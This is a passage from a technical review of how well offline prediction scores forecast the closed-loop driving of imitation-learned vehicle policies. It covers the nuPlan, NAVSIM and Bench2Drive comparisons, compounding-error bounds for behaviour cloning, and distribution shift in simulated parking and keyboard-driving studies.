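A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3 or 4% of the time, depending on the test. The 95% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about 2 to 29 percentage points.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests. Six networks make 15 pairs, and this one drew attention because its result is surprising. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although attempts at the same slot tend to succeed or fail together. Each learning rate had only one training run, so a different random seed might have changed the order.

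The loss still gave some indication of driving success. The two networks with the lowest losses had the highest and joint second-highest success rates, and the rank correlation between low loss and success across all six networks is about 0.46. The training objective also rewarded drawing an overhead map and estimating depth, so the loss may partly reflect skills other than choosing controls.

### Failures outside the held-out routes

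The held-out routes led into the same even-numbered slots as the training routes, so the loss might not reflect problems specific to the odd-numbered ones. Two test slots lay at the edge of the car park. To reach them, a car facing outwards had to drive up to the edge before reversing, which the early demonstrations never showed. Gao and colleagues added ten routes that started near the edge, but the version 1C network still parked in those slots only 16.7% of the time.

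With version 2B the rates rose to 66.7% and 50%. The new technique kept the car further from the edge, but the test was also easier, because cars heading for these slots no longer started half on the road outside. The equal success rates of 1C and 2B therefore come from slightly different tests.

Another test slot lay in the shadow of a streetlight, unlike any of the training slots. The team moved the simulated sun so that the shadow fell on the slots on either side, then recorded routes into them. Success in shaded slots improved, but the version 2B network still parked in the test slot on only two of six attempts and collided on the other four.

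The researchers watched the car drive and saw that it was going too fast, sometimes heading for the wrong slot or into a collision. They lowered the speed limit from 12 km/h forwards and 10 km/h in reverse to 7.5 km/h in both directions, then ran 384 attempts.

| Version 2B network | Original limits, 96 attempts | 7.5 km/h limit, 384 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Parked successfully | 77.1% | 85.2% |
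| Collided | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Left the car park | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Ran out of time | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| Average time when successful | 20.7 s | 22.1 s |

The fall in collisions is larger than chance would likely produce, while the evidence for a rise in success is borderline. The network hadn't changed, so its predictions and loss on the held-out recordings were the same before and after, and no score computed from those predictions could have forecast the improvement.

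Both human drivers parked successfully every time. The network trained to copy the new driver failed on 57 of 384 attempts, and the failures were concentrated in a few places. All 14 exits from the car park happened at the two edge slots, and 10 of the 11 collisions happened at two other slots, one of them the shaded slot. The network succeeded on every attempt in five slots, but on only 54% of attempts in the worst one.

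The keyboard-trained policy from the earlier project succeeded more often (91.4%) and was faster, averaging 15.7 seconds. On successful attempts, however, it parked less precisely, with an average position error of 0.30 metres, compared with 0.24 metres for the other policy, and an average heading error of 0.87 degrees, compared with 0.34. Which policy ranks higher can therefore depend on the driving result used to compare them. The policies also differed in driver, dataset and speed limit, so the keyboard's effect can't be isolated from this comparison.

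### When better forecasts went with worse driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found a negative relationship between open-loop (prediction) and closed-loop (driving) scores in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded real driving. The planners tested receive the exact positions of roads and vehicles instead of camera images. The open-loop score compares the planned path for the next eight seconds with the human driver's path. The closed-loop score is measured while the planner drives for 15 seconds, and covers collisions, progress, comfort and staying on the road. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

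| Planner | Type | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | Hand-written rules | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's path | Recording | 100 | 80 |

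Across the first six planners, the rank correlation between prediction scores and driving performance is about −0.77. IDM, a formula more than twenty years old, follows the middle of a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. In one scene, it chose a different lane from the human driver, so its open-loop prediction score was low, but it stayed on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, then drifted off the road as its small errors built up.

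IDM may have had an advantage, because the other cars in this test also followed an IDM rule. The nuPlan benchmark paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), raises the same concern about its own results. However, when Dauner and colleagues repeated the test with traffic that followed its recorded paths, IDM scored 76 instead of 77.

PDM-Hybrid helps explain the disagreement. It takes the path from PDM-Closed and uses a network to correct only the part more than two seconds ahead. This correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 but left the closed-loop score at 92, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of the path. Much of the open-loop score therefore measured how well the planner forecast driving that its current plan would never control. A keyboard policy's accuracy concerns the key to press now, so there is no reason to expect the same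 negative correlation.

### Good scores without a view of the road

Researchers also used open-loop scores to rank camera-based planners on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real city driving. They measured the average distance between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds, and how often the planned path hit another road user. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a network with no camera or lidar input, only data such as the car's speed and past path. Its average distance error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used those sensors.

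In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also removed the car's past path from the input, because a human driver had produced it. Their network received only the car's current motion and a navigation command.

| Planner | Average distance error | Hits another road user | Hits the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
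| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| Continue straight at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

By the two usual measures, the network without cameras was about as good as the leading planners. Li and colleagues attribute this to the data, 73.9% of which showed straight driving, where the car's current motion predicts most of its path over the next three seconds. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything around it, but its planned paths hardly got worse.

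Li and colleagues then added the last column, which counts planned paths that hit the road edge, and the network without cameras fell behind. They didn't let the planners drive, so the result is evidence of what the earlier scores missed, but it doesn't measure how well those scores forecast driving. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests, arguing that the fault lies in the choice of test scenes and measures. The new column supports the point about measures, since it changed the ranking without any closed-loop driving.

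### Scoring the consequences of a plan

*NAVSIM* (2024), the benchmark that Poh and colleagues used in their study of familiar roads, changes both the scenes and the measure. It removes scenes that a car could handle by keeping its speed and direction. On the full data, this strategy scored 79 out of 100 and the human driver scored 91. On the remaining scenes, the strategy scored 22 and the human driver scored 95.

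In the short simulation that follows each plan, the other road users keep to their recorded paths. The score is

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Every term lies between 0 and 1. NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures the car's progress along the route, TTC measures whether it stays a safe amount of time away from a collision, and C measures comfort.

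This formula doesn't use the recorded human path. In the earlier obstacle example, a policy that passed safely on the opposite side from the expert had the same accuracy as one that crashed. If the obstacle is a stopped car, the crash sets NC to 0, which makes the whole NAVSIM score 0. The safe policy scores $(4.5 + 5 + 2)/12$, or about 0.96, if it makes 90% of the possible progress and keeps a safe and comfortable path.

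Researchers need a map and the positions of all nearby road users to compute such a score. A simulator can supply both for keyboard recordings, but it can also let the policy drive, so the score would mainly save time when researchers have many saved networks to compare.

The NAVSIM team compared the NAVSIM score with closed-loop driving in nuPlan for 151 planner variants. For each of the five types of planner, it predicted the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's path-matching score did. Some of that agreement is expected, because the NAVSIM formula reimplements most of nuPlan's closed-loop score over a shorter period. The team warns that a high score does not guarantee good closed-loop driving, since the test leaves out other drivers' reactions and the build-up of errors.

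A comparison with a different simulator is more convincing. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight methods with scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes. Bench2Drive's driving score is the share of each route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions.

| Method | NAVSIM score | Collision sub-score | Progress sub-score | Bench2Drive score |
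|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores is 0.90, which strongly supports this kind of open-loop test. For distance from the recorded path, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods, but the correlation calculated from the seven pairs of numbers they print is only −0.14. A useful error measure should produce a negative correlation, but both values are too weak to mean much with only seven methods.

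The correlation of 0.90 is also based on only eight methods, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Much of the agreement comes from the three lowest-scoring methods, which rank in the same order on both benchmarks. Among the other five, the rank correlation is 0.6. The score would therefore be less useful to a developer choosing between good policies than a correlation of 0.90 suggests.

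The collision sub-score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the Bench2Drive score, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference to measure. SafeDrive had the best collision sub-score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say the scoring rules used for this table count slow driving separately, so the reason remains unclear.

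The Bench2Drive score combines route completion and infractions, so a method can rank highly by finishing more routes or by having fewer collisions. The 0.90 therefore measures how well NAVSIM forecasts this combined result, not how well an open-loop score forecasts collisions alone.

Starting some of the tests away from the recorded path may improve the forecast. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a two-stage version of the NAVSIM test and reports a strong correlation with closed-loop results, especially for learned planners. This is consistent with the improvement that Codevilla and colleagues got from side cameras. However, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends adding a closed-loop test with reacting traffic. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also treats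 open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators.

### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) improved the forecast of driving performance without using a map or the positions of other vehicles. They tested 82 variants of a driving network on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with a scripted expert providing the demonstrations. In these tests, the two measures that had done best on ordinary forward-camera recordings in 2018 had correlations with the driving score of 0.22 (the error in choosing left, straight or right) and 0.56 (the relative error).

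Their new measure gives more weight to frames on which the network is unsure. They run the network several times on each frame with random parts switched off, and calculate the variance $u_i$ of its outputs. If $\ell_i$ is the ordinary error on frame $i$ and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the weighting, the basic quantity is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\,\ell_i$$

A mistake counts for more at a junction where the network's answers vary than on an easy straight where it gives nearly the same answer every time. Aich and colleagues combined several averages weighted this way and reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best existing measure. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained networks instead.

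The gain from 0.61 to 0.69 is modest. Even if the 82 variants were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79, but many were the same network at different stages of training, or with parts switched off to make it drive worse. The researchers also tuned the weights used to combine the averages. If they used the same 82 variants to do so, the result would look better than it would on new networks. In a small test with a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, the plain absolute error forecast the driving score better than the weighted one.

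The fall from 0.65 to 0.22 for the three-way choice matters for keyboard projects because that measure closely resembles action-prediction accuracy. Aich and colleagues used harder routes, let the networks control speed as well as steering, and used a driving score that penalizes infractions. They also set the threshold at half of full steering, so gentle turns counted as straight. Together, the two studies do not provide a fixed rate for converting accuracy into driving ability.

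### Improving one type of network

Prediction scores may be more reliable when researchers compare versions of one design. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo trained a series of networks on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. As they used more computing power for training, the prediction loss and the number of failed closed-loop tests fell together. They argue that earlier studies found weaker links between the two measures because those studies compared networks with different designs and training objectives.

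This is the largest study in favour of open-loop scores, but its definition of failure makes agreement between those scores and driving performance more likely. A test counts as failed if the car causes a collision, or if it makes much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of the three conditions therefore measure similarity to the human, which is also what the loss rewards. The researchers also adjusted the networks to be about equally assertive before testing them, which removed another possible source of disagreement.

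In the parking study, prediction scores didn't reliably forecast driving performance, even among networks of the same design. Across six such networks trained on the same routes, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.46. These networks covered a much narrower range of quality than Waymo's series, and a score may fail to separate similar networks even if it separates very weak ones from very strong ones.

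Studies that vary the amount of training data disagree about whether driving improves along with prediction. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), both prediction losses and closed-loop results for behaviour cloning improved steadily with more training scenes. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), open-loop error also fell steadily with more data, but closed-loop driving did not keep improving in the same way.

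## How a driver's own errors lead to unfamiliar states

Lower prediction error does not necessarily improve driving, partly because the policy's own mistakes take the car to states that the expert never reached.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the states in the training data and those met while driving. It can come from the surroundings. Snow, an unknown town or a car with weaker brakes would put any driver, including the expert, into new states. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies imitation under such changes and lets the policy abstain partway through a task.

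The shift can also come from the policy's own errors. Even when the road, light and car match the recordings, the policy may press a key late and take the car somewhere the expert never went. Having the expert drive again helps tell the two causes apart. If the new drive looks like the old recordings, the surroundings haven't changed, and the policy's actions produced the unfamiliar views. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, also distinguishes this self-caused shift from poor fitting of the recorded actions and from the averaging of different strategies.

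The causes can combine, since a strange shadow may trigger the first late press. In what follows the surroundings stay fixed.

### A late tap on a gentle bend

Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide drives at 8 metres per second along the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, with 0.85 metres on each side. The policy picks a key ten times a second. The road begins to bend left with a radius of 80 metres. For simplicity, assume that the car follows the bend exactly while "left" is held and goes straight when no key is down. In every demonstration, the driver pressed "left" at frame 0 and stayed within 0.3 metres of the middle, but the policy presses it at frame 5.

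| Frame | Distance right of the middle | Angle towards the kerb | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0° | Presses nothing |
| 5 | 0.10 m | 2.9° | Presses "left" |
| 10 | 0.30 m | 2.9° | Holds "left" |
| 15 | 0.50 m | 2.9° | Lets go |
| 20 | 0.80 m | 5.7° | Presses nothing |
| 21 | 0.88 m | 6.3° | Right wheels reach the kerb |

From frame 5 to frame 15, the policy presses the same key as the driver, but the car drifts 4 centimetres further right each frame because it is pointing at the kerb. Even if the policy had held "left" throughout, the wheels would have reached the kerb at frame 24. The car needs a tighter turn than the driver ever made on this bend, and the recordings contain no label for such a turn.

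After frame 10 the car is further out than in any demonstration of the bend. Suppose the only recorded views with the kerb this close come from approaches to right turns, where the driver had moved over and was pressing no keys. The policy follows those examples and releases the key at frame 15, so the car reaches the kerb three frames sooner. This process, in which one mistake leads to less familiar states and so to further mistakes, is *compounding error*. An open-loop test on a one-minute recording that included the bend would show 5 wrong frames out of 600, an accuracy of 99.2%.

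*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a real case from a racing video game, in which a linear formula learned from a person's driving to turn screen images into steering angles. The formula was flexible enough for the task, and its error on held-out frames was close to its training error, so overfitting wasn't the problem. It still failed three or four times a lap, however much data it had. DAgger, a method in which the teacher also labels states that the learner reached, soon cut the failures to almost zero. Because it used the same number of examples, this is unusually direct evidence that the failures were caused by states missing from the person's demonstrations.

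The evidence from traffic is harder to interpret. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Imitation Policy Improvement for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, let a cloned policy control one vehicle among replayed recordings of real traffic. The policy succeeded in 39% to 77% of runs, depending on the scene. After they added examples from states the policy had reached to the training data and retrained it, it succeeded in 81% to 93%. But the new labels came from a planning program that knew in advance how every other vehicle would move, so part of the gain may come from better labels.

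### The quadratic bound

How much harm can a small error rate do? Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit that grows with the square of the length of the task. Their result needs three quantities:

- $T$ is the number of decisions in the drive.
- $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert reaches. For a keyboard policy it is one minus the true action-prediction accuracy.
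- $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, where each frame costs between 0 and 1. If a bad frame costs 1 and a good one 0, $J$ is the expected number of bad frames.

With $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi^*$ for the expert, the bound is

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

To derive it, imagine two identical cars that start together, one driven by the policy and the other by the expert, with the same traffic and the same chance events. As long as the policy picks the expert's actions, both cars are in the same state. Let $e_t$ be the probability that the policy errs in the state that the expert reaches at step $t$. The policy's first mistake happens in a state that the two cars share, so the probability that it comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. Nothing is known about what the policy does afterwards. In the worst case, each of the $T-t+1$ frames from the mistake onwards costs 1 more than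 the expert's. Adding up the possibilities gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

The last step holds because the $e_t$ average to $\epsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of frames in which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of frames that mistake can affect.

If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first sum is $T(T+1)\epsilon/2$, about half the bound. Reaching the full bound requires early mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example from the earlier paper in which the policy's total cost is $(1-\epsilon T)J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. A policy would have this cost if it erred with probability $\epsilon T$ at the first step, never erred elsewhere on the expert's path,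 and incurred the full cost of every frame after a mistake.

The proof assumes that the surroundings are the same as in the recordings, that $\epsilon$ is the true error rate on new expert drives, and that each frame has a cost of at most 1. It assumes nothing about the car, the network or the training method, which is why the bound is so pessimistic. Because the cost per frame is capped, a crash counts for no more than putting a wheel on the verge, unless the frames after the crash also count as bad.

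### One minute at ten frames a second

One minute of driving at ten frames a second has $T = 600$ frames, and an accuracy of 99.9% means an error rate of $\epsilon = 0.001$. If a mistake is equally likely on every frame and something corrects each mistake immediately, the expected number of bad frames is $600 \times 0.001 = 0.6$.

If the policy never recovers, frame $t$ is bad whenever a mistake has happened by then, which has probability $1 - 0.999^t$. The expected number of bad frames is

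$$\sum_{t=1}^{600}\left(1-0.999^t\right) \;=\; 600 - \frac{0.999\,\left(1-0.999^{600}\right)}{0.001} \;\approx\; 600 - 450.9 \;\approx\; 149$$

Without recovery, the driver loses an average of 149 frames, a quarter of a one-minute drive. The bound is 360 frames. The driver makes no mistake in 55% of drives and loses about 330 frames in each of the others. In a two-minute drive, the average loss without recovery rises to 502 frames, while the average with instant correction only doubles, from 0.6 to 1.2.

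Real driving lies between these extremes. Suppose that on each frame a car in a bad state has a chance $r$ of getting back to normal driving. The probability $b_t$ that frame $t$ is bad then follows

$$b_t = (1-r)\,b_{t-1} + \epsilon\,(1-b_{t-1}), \qquad b_0 = 0$$

| Chance of recovery per frame | Average time to recover | Expected bad frames out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | one frame | 0.6 |
| 5% | 2 seconds | 11 |
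| 1% | 10 seconds | 46 |
| 0.1% | 100 seconds | 126 |
| 0% | never | 149 |

The 126 also follows from a formula that Ross and colleagues quote from older work on predicting sequences. The formula shows that quadratic growth can happen. The policy is 99.9% accurate on the expert's frames in every row, so no one can tell from a held-out score which row applies.

Whether a driver can recover from an error depends partly on the car and the task. A single wrong tap on a wide, empty road does little harm, particularly if the conversion script straightens the wheels when the key is released. A car that has rolled over a stop line can't undo it. A stalled car, like those Codevilla and colleagues found, is in no immediate danger, but its recovery rate is close to zero.

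Ross and colleagues express this forgiveness as a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They show that the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. If the expert could repair any mistake within two seconds, $u$ would be about 20 and the limit would be 12 bad frames. However, in this theorem $\epsilon$ is the error rate on states that the policy reaches, which recordings of the expert don't measure. A policy that hasn't learned to recover from its mistakes can have a high error rate on those states, even when $u$ is small.

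The quadratic bound is uninformative for most real policies, because once $\epsilon$ exceeds $1/T$, it allows more bad frames than the drive contains. A one-minute drive at ten frames a second has 600 frames, so the bound is informative only when accuracy is above 99.83%. At 97% accuracy, it allows 10,800 bad frames. Kieto, who cites the bound for driving at 20 decisions a second, counts 72,000 decisions in an hour, which would require an accuracy above 99.998%.

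Kieto's policy drove for hours on empty roads without a collision. It sometimes left the road and steered back, although its training data contained no recordings of recoveries. The closest examples were the starts of the recordings, each of which began up to 0.25 metres and 3 degrees off the lane's centre line. Kieto didn't log these drives or count the recoveries. The policy may be able to recover because the lane points it receives from the simulator's map still show where the lane is after the car has left it.

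The theorem gives only an upper limit, so these drives don't contradict it. Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, meaning how long one mistake continues to matter. If mistakes fade within 20 frames, a minute consists of 30 short problems, and the bound falls from 360 to $30 \times 20^2 \times 0.001 = 12$. That figure assumes the policy recovers from its mistakes, and the recordings don't show whether it does.

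### When longer drives do no extra harm

Ross and Bagnell take $\epsilon$ as given. Later theory asks how small training can make it. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarize a result that Foster, Block and Misra published in 2024. Suppose there are $n$ complete recorded drives, and training picks the policy with the lowest logarithmic loss from a list $\Pi$ of $|\Pi|$ candidates. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state, the extra cost is at most of the order of

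$$\frac{T\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Earlier analyses had given $T^2/n$. As a share of the drive, the new limit is $\log|\Pi|/n$ for a drive of any length.

The proof uses whole drives instead of single frames. The logarithmic losses over a drive add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's entire sequence of actions. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the candidate policy that makes the recorded drives most likely. If that policy's drives are almost indistinguishable from the expert's, their average costs are almost equal.

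This is compatible with the quadratic bound because longer drives also provide more labels, $nT$ in total. Under these conditions, the error rate $\epsilon$ therefore falls to roughly $\log|\Pi|/(nT)$. Substituting this into $T^2\epsilon$ gives $T\log|\Pi|/n$.

This result requires one candidate on the list to reproduce the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when none does, performance under logarithmic loss again gets worse as the sequence grows longer. What the policy learns must also carry over from one part of the drive to another. If the policy must learn each stretch of road separately, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic growth returns. For an expert who acts partly at random, the limit shrinks more slowly with data, as $T\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/n}$.

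The formula is also of little use for calculating an actual limit. A network with 14,065 parameters, the size that Samak and colleagues used, has $2^{450{,}080}$ possible settings if each parameter takes 32 bits, which makes $\log|\Pi|$ about 312,000. With 20 recorded laps, the formula would limit the share of the drive lost to 15,600, but that share can never exceed 1. Less crude ways to count candidates exist, but the theorem is much more informative about how errors grow with the length of a drive than about how well a particular network will drive it.

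### Steering errors that grow

All of this relies on actions being clearly right or wrong. With continuous steering, a prediction of 0.2999 for a label of 0.3 is strictly wrong but harmless, so the theory has to be based on the size of errors instead of their number.

Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the expert's path, $\delta$ the new deviation that each imperfect prediction adds, and $\lambda$ the factor by which the car and the policy together multiply the existing deviation from one frame to the next:

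$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + \delta$$

Suppose $\delta$ is one centimetre. After 100 frames, the car is 10 centimetres off the path if $\lambda$ is 0.9, one metre off if it is 1, and 26 metres off if it is 1.05. A held-out recording gives a rough estimate of $\delta$ but little information about $\lambda$, which depends on how the policy steers when the car is off the path.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that $\lambda$ alone can cause large errors. They consider systems in which disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The expert is deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the state. In some of these systems, every smooth, deterministic policy learned from recordings can still have an error in use that exceeds its error on the expert's states by a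 factor exponential in the number of steps. Adding random noise of a fixed kind to the policy doesn't help.

The argument uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert would destabilize the other's world, and the recordings don't contain enough information to tell which world the learner is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would imitate the expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states must destabilize one of the worlds, where its small errors grow exponentially.

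In a simulation of one such system, ordinary cloning with squared error went badly off course. Zero control and purely random control had larger errors at first but ended with smaller errors than every learned policy, because their errors didn't accumulate. The theorem shows what can happen under conditions that look harmless, but these systems were built to be difficult, and a car on a road may behave better. Policies that use history, change abruptly between states or randomize differently in different states can avoid exponential error growth, as can ordinary cloning when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path. If the system itself is unstable, though, errors grow exponentially in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

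A popular way to limit compounding errors is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before using a new observation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that errors can otherwise grow as fast as $2^T$, and that chunking reduces this growth. A policy that predicts each action from older states gets exactly the same reduction, so making fewer decisions isn't essential. Both methods probably help because a new deviation can't immediately distort the next action.

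Acting on old information is only safe if errors fade by themselves in the meantime. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested this by following errors from individual states, with and without replanning. Few states were clearly stable, and errors commonly grew in the states where the growth rate was clear. A single growth rate $\lambda$ is a simplification, because the rate varied between states and with the period measured, as errors often grew at first and then levelled off. The paper concludes that standard imitation shouldn't be expected to produce recovery from errors reliably.

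The controller that turns a policy's outputs into motion also affects the risk of failure. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyses robots whose policy outputs a target position and whose feedback controller moves them towards it. Seo's upper bound on the probability of failure depends on the validation loss multiplied by how strongly the controller amplifies errors, so a system with lower loss may be more likely to fail. In the standard model Seo studies, stiffer controllers increase the variation in position and more damping reduces it.

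The script that converts key presses into steering values has a similar effect. The same wrong press produces a much larger steering value in CommonRoad-Game than in the parking script, so two policies with equal accuracy on keys could stray from the road by very different amounts. Seo treats the errors as independent, which is optimistic for driving because, as in the late tap example, the first error can make the second more likely.

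### Keyboard data and the theorems

The quadratic bound suits recorded key presses better than steering values because there are only a few options, each prediction is either right or wrong, and the usual training loss is log loss. However, if the test set contains near-copies of training frames, the estimate of $\epsilon$ will be too small.

The larger difficulty is that a person's key presses also depend on things the current image doesn't show, such as how long the key has been down, so a policy given only that image can't get every label right. Suppose a driver changes keys 40 times in 1,000 frames and the policy is one frame late on half the changes. Then $\epsilon$ is 0.02, and $T^2\epsilon$ for a 600-frame drive is 7,200. The bound holds, but it counts each late frame as a potentially ruinous error, though most would barely change the car's position.

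The same dependence on memory undermines the 2024 result, which requires a policy that can match the expert exactly. A policy that sees only a single image cannot do this when the expert relies on memory. A longer history would bring the policy closer, but it might then learn to copy previous actions. Two people sharing the keyboard, as in the Udacity study, also resemble one partly random expert, so the slower rate applies. Since $n$ is the number of drives, twenty laps count as twenty examples, even if they contain thousands of frames.

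The quadratic theorem doesn't apply to continuous steering values. Its proof allows another loss in place of right-or-wrong scoring only if that loss is never smaller. Missing a label by 0.05 gives a right-or-wrong loss of 1 but a squared error of 0.0025, so a low squared error can't replace $\epsilon$. The parking script's labels take only 15 values, however, so the theory for discrete actions applies to a policy that picks from those 15.

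Cao and Xie study the step in between, in which a programmer sorts continuous actions into bins. If $\epsilon_q$ is the average rounding error and the expert acts partly at random, the extra cost is at most of the order of

$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}} + T^2\epsilon_q$$

More recordings shrink the first term but not the second. Fixed bins are safer than groupings learned by a network, because a fixed bin limits the rounding error everywhere, while a learned grouping can be accurate on the expert's states and still lead to very different driving. The parking script avoids loss from rounding because it rounds before the car moves, so the driver was already steering with rounded values. Sorting CommonRoad-Game's finer steering values into "left", "straight" and "right" after recording does cause this loss.

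Cao and Xie's result holds only under two further conditions. The policy's choice of action must change gradually as the state changes, and the effect of a past difference in steering must fade if both cars then receive the same commands. The late tap violates the second condition. The policy and the driver pressed the same key from frame 5 to frame 15, but the gap between their paths kept growing. A car's speed tends to settle under a constant throttle, but its heading and its position in the lane don't correct themselves.

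An error that does not fade is a milder problem than one that grows exponentially. On a straight road with no steering, a car travelling at 8 metres per second with a heading error of one degree drifts sideways at a steady 14 centimetres per second. It would drift faster only if the policy steered the wrong way.

The condition for Simchowitz and colleagues' favourable result seems easier for a keyboard project to meet. The expert's corrections must keep the car stable, and the recordings must be spread around the usual path. A person who taps through bends probably wanders more than a scripted driver, which might help, but accuracy alone can't show whether the spread is wide enough. Kieto proposes a direct test, not yet run, that would start the car one, two or three metres to either side of the lane's centre line, at angles of up to 30 degrees. The policy would have five seconds to bring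 the car within half a metre of the centre and 5 degrees of the lane's direction, and would have to keep it there for a second.

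## Roads, light and traffic missing from the demonstrations

Even a policy that never pressed a key late would encounter states absent from the demonstrations if the road, light, traffic or car changed.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | What held-out frames from the same laps reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The same road at dusk or in rain | Nothing, if every lap had the same light and weather |
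| Layout | Another town, or a roundabout | Nothing, because the road is the same |
| Behaviour of other road users | Dense traffic, or a car that runs a red light | Only what happened to differ between laps |
| Vehicle response | Weaker steering, or brakes that act late | Nothing |

Turning the light by only a few degrees made the mountain-road policy in the Udacity study need help. The parking policy failed on most attempts at one shaded slot.

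For the first three changes, a researcher can record the expert again at dusk, in another town or in heavier traffic, and score the policy's predictions on the new frames. A change in the car is harder to detect this way, because the policy doesn't control the car in an open-loop test. If worn steering gives only four-fifths of the usual curvature, a key press that used to produce an arc with a 20-metre radius now produces one of 25 metres, and the car comes out of a right-angle bend five metres wide of its usual path. A person would notice and hold the key longer. The policy might do so too, but its accuracy on the old recording would be the same whether or not it did.

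These changes can also occur together. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020) tests policies cloned in a single CARLA town on scenes that include hills, roundabouts and unusual turns. A hill changes both the view and how much speed a given throttle produces.

### New towns, weather and traffic in CARLA

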